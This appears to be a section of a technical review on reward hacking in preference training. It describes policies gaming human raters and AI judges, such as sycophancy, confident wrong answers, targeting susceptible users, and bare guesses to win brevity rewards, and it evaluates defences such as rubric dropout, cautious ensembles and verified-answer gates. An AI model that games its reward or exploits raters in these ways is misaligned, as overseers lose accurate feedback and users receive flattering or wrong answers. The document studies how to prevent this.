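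The closest test of individual preference for flattery is an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Each of 500 American adults described a personal problem, talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and chose one to continue with. The experiment can measure how many people choose the sycophantic chatbot, but not whether their preference lasts, because each person chose only once.

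No study appears to have measured how many human raters fall for each exploit that a policy learns when trained on the judgments of a varied pool of people. Kohli's estimate of effective votes among people cannot be used for this because it concerns ordinary labelling errors. Researchers would need to show the same raters many pairs of responses that differ only in the exploit, and repeat some pairs to measure noise. Estimating one person's susceptibility to within ten percentage points would take about 100 comparisons for each exploit. Developers who record which rater gave each label could use their existing data to make rough estimates for common features such as length, but exploits that appear only after training would require new judgments.

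## Random criteria, cautious aggregation and trusted checks as protection

If most raters share a weakness, adding more raters will not remove it. A developer can still change how it turns their verdicts into a reward, or check responses against a source that does not share the weakness.

### Dropping criteria at random

The method in *Rubric Dropout* randomizes the reward. An AI judge marks each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt (nearly 30 on average), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. At each training step, the method leaves a random 30 to 50% of the criteria out of the reward. It leaves out the same ones for all 16 responses to a prompt so that their rewards are comparable. The judge already marks every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra calls.

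The researchers trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on a separate benchmark in the same field, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplying the gold score. These are the results for a model with eight billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
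| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. On the medical benchmark, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

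Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated the 50% dropout run only for a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. Chance could therefore explain the two-point medical gain in the table, though probably not the seven-point gain on ResearchQA.

### Why does dropout help at all?

An attacker who averages over random choices should not be troubled by dropout. Let u be a response's lead over its group on the full rubric, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

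mean = (1 − f) u

variance = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is the response's mark on it minus the group's average mark. The mean shrinks by the same factor for every response, so the best policy is the same as before. Any benefit must come from how learning proceeds.

*Rubric Dropout* suggests that the variance in the reward matters. Suppose one response leads by six points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability one half, both lead by three points on average, but the first response's lead disappears half of the time and the second's only 1.6% of the time. If noisy rewards are harder to learn from, the model will be slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion than to learn broad improvements. The paper offers this only as an intuition, and Wei and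 colleagues found that adding noise to a reward can speed up learning.

Dividing by the standard deviation may matter more. As an invented example, suppose an exploit satisfies one heavily weighted criterion and spreads the group's scores by 3 points (one standard deviation). Real quality shows up in many small criteria, which good responses tend to meet together, and spreads the scores by 1 point. If the two are unrelated, their influence on the training signal is:

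| Criteria in use | Exploit | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Half of the small ones, and the exploit's | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Half of the small ones, without the exploit's | 0 | 1 |
| **Average of the last two rows** | **0.49** | **0.58** |

When the exploit's criterion is dropped, the division magnifies the differences in quality that remain, so quality has more influence than the exploit on average, although the exploit's share of the undivided reward has not changed. In this example the protection comes from the training algorithm, and an optimizer that averaged the undivided reward would bypass it. The exploit also still earns reward, which fits the continued decline in the gold scores. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

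Dropping one criterion has little effect if another rewards the same thing. A medical rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, has three criteria about the age at which the injury becomes rare. If each is dropped independently half of the time, all three are absent only one time in eight, so a stock sentence about age would nearly always earn some credit. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half of the time.

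This raised late gold scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. The largest gain was in the only setting with repeated runs, where the other pair of runs favoured independent dropout by 1.1 points. Still, the reasoning also applies to people. If Ana and Chloe both believe a confident wrong answer, leaving out Ana at random does little to counter it.

### Rotating judges and instructions

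A developer could also change the judge at random. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) compared this with having judges take turns, using five AI judges to rank models. With five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time with a single judge, 33% with judges picked at random and 20% with judges in rotation. Rotation works better than random choice because every judge appears equally often, so lenient and strict judges balance out. Zhu and colleagues note that it doesn't remove a bias the whole panel shares.

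Rotating judges is less necessary in training. If one judge scores all the responses to a prompt, GRPO removes the effect of that judge's leniency by subtracting the group's mean score. If different judges score different responses in the group, a response may score higher than the others only because its judge was lenient. Rotation would still dilute exploits that fool only some judges, but averaging all the judges' scores dilutes them equally. As with random choice between classifiers, the protection depends on how few exploits fool most of the judges. No published experiment appears to compare training with rotating judges against training with a fixed panel.

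*AgentTune* (2026), a software package for training AI agents, picks the judge's instructions at random for each call so that a policy cannot adapt to one fixed wording. This should stop exploits that depend on the wording. But Kohli found that rewording the instructions hardly changed how often judges made the same mistakes, and if that result holds more widely, random instructions will not stop many other exploits.

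*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) instead averages over the random choices, taking the mean reward across six wordings of the scoring instruction and 12 random versions of the reward model's last layer. In a small PPO test, the gold score kept rising when training used this reward, but rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model. Averaging may not account for most of the benefit. On one dataset, adding a scoring instruction alone raised the reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%, and adding both kinds of averaging raised it only to 75.5%.

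### The mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement

A panel's scores can also be combined more cautiously. One rule uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a penalty that grows as the scores spread out. In this invented example the penalty is half the variance:

| Response | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.7 |
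| Exploit that Ben sees through | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7.7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Excellent answer that Ben misjudges | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7.7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Exploit that fools everyone | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The exploit that Ben sees through would beat the good answer on the mean. Both cautious rules reject it, but they also give Ben a veto. The second and third rows have identical scores, so no rule that uses only the scores can reject one and keep the other. The exploit in the last row wins under all three rules.

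When an answer's score is the lowest any rater gives it, each rater has a veto, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone who uses it. If one rater in ten sees through an exploit, a panel of ten includes at least one such rater 65% of the time, and a panel of thirty 96% of the time. An excellent answer that one rater in ten dislikes for a bad reason is vetoed just as often. The lowest score is also noisier than the average. With nine raters whose errors are independent and normally distributed, its variance is more than three times as large.

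*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of these rules for language models. A large gold reward model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They then repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

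With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses and clean labels, all three rules ended about 30% above the average single reward model, and none overoptimized. With flipped labels, the improvement was as much as 75%, but the gold score fell late in the process under the mean, though not under the minimum or the penalty.

Reinforcement learning was harder to protect. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without visibly reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final score considerably.

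Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed. With noisy labels, disagreement grew by about two and a half times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it was trained with the penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models overrated. The cautious rules work well against such errors, which differ between reward models because of chance in training. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, the study could not test errors that human raters share.

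Later results are less favourable. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that all their reward models rewarded, and taking the minimum score cannot block those. In Afrin and Shihab's maths test, the minimum and the penalty each produced 13 right answers, and the mean produced 12. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that chooses which items to show users, subtracts a disagreement penalty from the average score of several reward models, each trained on different parts of the data. Its designers acknowledge that this does not correct any bias that all the models share.

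### Protecting the worst-off group

The minimum can also apply to groups of people instead of single scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy to maximize

min_u F_u(π) − β · KL

where F_u(π) is the policy's average reward from group u and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Single slips matter less here, because each group's reward is already an average.

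In the earlier example, 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, so a reward model fitted to votes scores A higher. Without the KL penalty, max-min training would give B 91% of the time and A 9%, so both groups would get an average value of 0.91. Always giving B would raise the overall mean to 0.94, but the majority would get only 0.90.

Even a small group can block an exploit that it recognizes. If accountants were a tenth of the pool and had their own reward model, the wrong tax answer would score badly with them, and the policy would have to give a better one. This requires the developer to know which groups matter and to collect enough labels from each. A small group with a shared misconception can also block a correct answer, and an exploit that pleases every group raises the minimum score as well as the mean.

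### Giving reliable raters more weight

Another approach is to estimate which raters to trust. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented at the ICML conference, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start by guessing the right verdict for each comparison. They then estimate how often each rater picks the first response, the second or a tie when each of these is the right verdict. They use these estimates to improve their guesses, and repeat both steps until the numbers settle. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, and those that look like ties drop out.

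On MultiPref, with 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.65. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO, the method raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Results improved in most other settings but fell slightly in a few. Some of the gain came from discarding doubtful comparisons, since the share treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Just removing the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half of the improvement.

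The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very little, so the scores are weak evidence of how reliable those raters are. HelpSteer2's public data do not identify raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity.

A more basic weakness is that the method measures reliability by agreement with a consensus that the same raters produced. Suppose Ana and Chloe give the same verdict on ten tax questions and are wrong about three of them, while Ben is right about all ten. The method would tend to treat Ana and Chloe as perfectly reliable and Ben as right 70% of the time, so it would give the most accurate rater the least weight.

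Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, let the policy take part in this judgement. If a rater is reliable with probability η and the policy gives the rater's choice a probability p of being the better response, the chance that the label is right is

w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

At η = 0.7, if the policy is undecided (p = 0.5), the label is accepted with 70% confidence. If the policy strongly favours the opposite answer (p = 0.1), w falls to 21%, and training mostly pushes against the label. The method improved win rates by up to seven points on a standard benchmark, so many of the overruled labels were probably mistakes. But if the policy already favours confident wrong answers, the method would overrule the accountant who objects to them. Cao and colleagues state that their method treats structured disagreement between people as equivalent to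 noise.

### Hiding the rater from the policy

If a policy has no information about who will rate its response, training favours responses that get high average approval across the whole pool of raters. In the earlier example, only 2% of users were susceptible to an exploit, but they made up 27% of those who asked for reassurance. When the users who asked for reassurance rate their own conversations, 62% approve of the exploit and 60% approve of an honest answer. If a random user rates the conversation instead, approval of the exploit falls to 51%, and training discourages it.

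Developers can keep raters anonymous to the model by removing stored profiles, assigning raters at random and having one person hold the conversation while another rates it. Removing only the sensitive details probably isn't enough, because Williams and colleagues' model could also pick out users to target from harmless clues or from their replies alone. Using a separate rater avoids that problem, but a stranger would have to read private conversations and may not know what the user needed. The model would also lose feedback that could help it serve different users well. Anonymity doesn't protect against an exploit that most people fall for, since the model can use it on everyone.

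### Fresh raters and held-out judges

Raters not used in training are useful as a check. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the gold judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. Those scores were still enough to show when to stop training. Without dropout, the best checkpoints scored 31.2 and 67.5 on the two benchmarks, higher than the late averages with dropout (30.1 and 57.4). These peak scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest of about 30 measurements. Picking the best checkpoint this way also optimizes slightly against the gold judge, though far less than training on its scores would.

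Fresh labels can also repair a reward model. If raters compare the policy's latest responses, they are likely to mark down the answers that end in a proverb, and a retrained reward model will stop rewarding them. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels in advance and left open whether cautious rules would help as much with regular retraining.

Even a thousand new raters from the same population as Chloe may be fooled, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were. To expose the wrong tax answer, a developer needs to use accountants as raters or give raters more time per answer.

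### Verified answers as a gate

A verified answer can reveal an error that every rater makes. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented their model's collapse by showing the judge known answers to 1% of the problems. Protection also depends on how a developer combines such a check with other rewards.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short response. When they added the two rewards, the models often stopped solving the problems. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, one model gave only the answer 1, when the correct answer is 4. A bare guess always earns the point for brevity, while careful working that is right 60% of the time but too long earns 0.6 points on average. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

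They solve this by giving credit for brevity only if the answer is correct, so the guess above would earn nothing. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way got at least one right answer in four attempts on 58.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues chose which reward would act as the gate by briefly training the policy on each reward separately and picking the one that changed the policy least. In every test, this was the correctness reward.

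As with brevity, a policy can often win rater approval more easily than it can solve the problem. A developer could therefore count approval only for answers that pass a check, so that a confident tone would not raise the score of a wrong answer. *AgentTune* applies a cruder version, capping the judge's score at 0.2 out of 1 if an answer shares no words with the documents it should be based on. A policy could avoid the cap by copying a few words. Approval would still count for wrong answers that the check misses, as when a checker accepted every response containing "python", and many requests have no answer that anyone can verify.

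This table summarizes how each protection affects the different kinds of rater error:

| Protection | Rater noise | Differences between raters | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random criteria | Adds noise to the reward | No direct effect | May slow exploits that depend on one criterion |
| Rotating judges | Averages out over many labels | Balances leniency, dilutes exploits that fool few judges | No effect |
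| Minimum score | More sensitive to slips than the mean | Blocks an exploit if one rater objects, but gives that rater a veto | No effect |
| Disagreement penalty | Also penalizes responses with noisy scores | Similar to the minimum, but less strict | No effect |
| Max-min over groups | Averages out within large groups | Protects the groups the developer has identified | No effect if all groups share it |
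| Reliability weighting | Reduces it | Tends to treat it as noise | No correction, and may silence raters who are right |
| Hiding the rater | No effect | Prevents targeting | No effect |
| Fresh raters | Expose or replace old labelling errors | Reveal exploits that fooled only the earlier raters | Help only if the new raters do not share it |
| Verified answers | Remove it where a check exists | Remove their effect on whether an answer counts as correct | Correct the errors that the check can detect |
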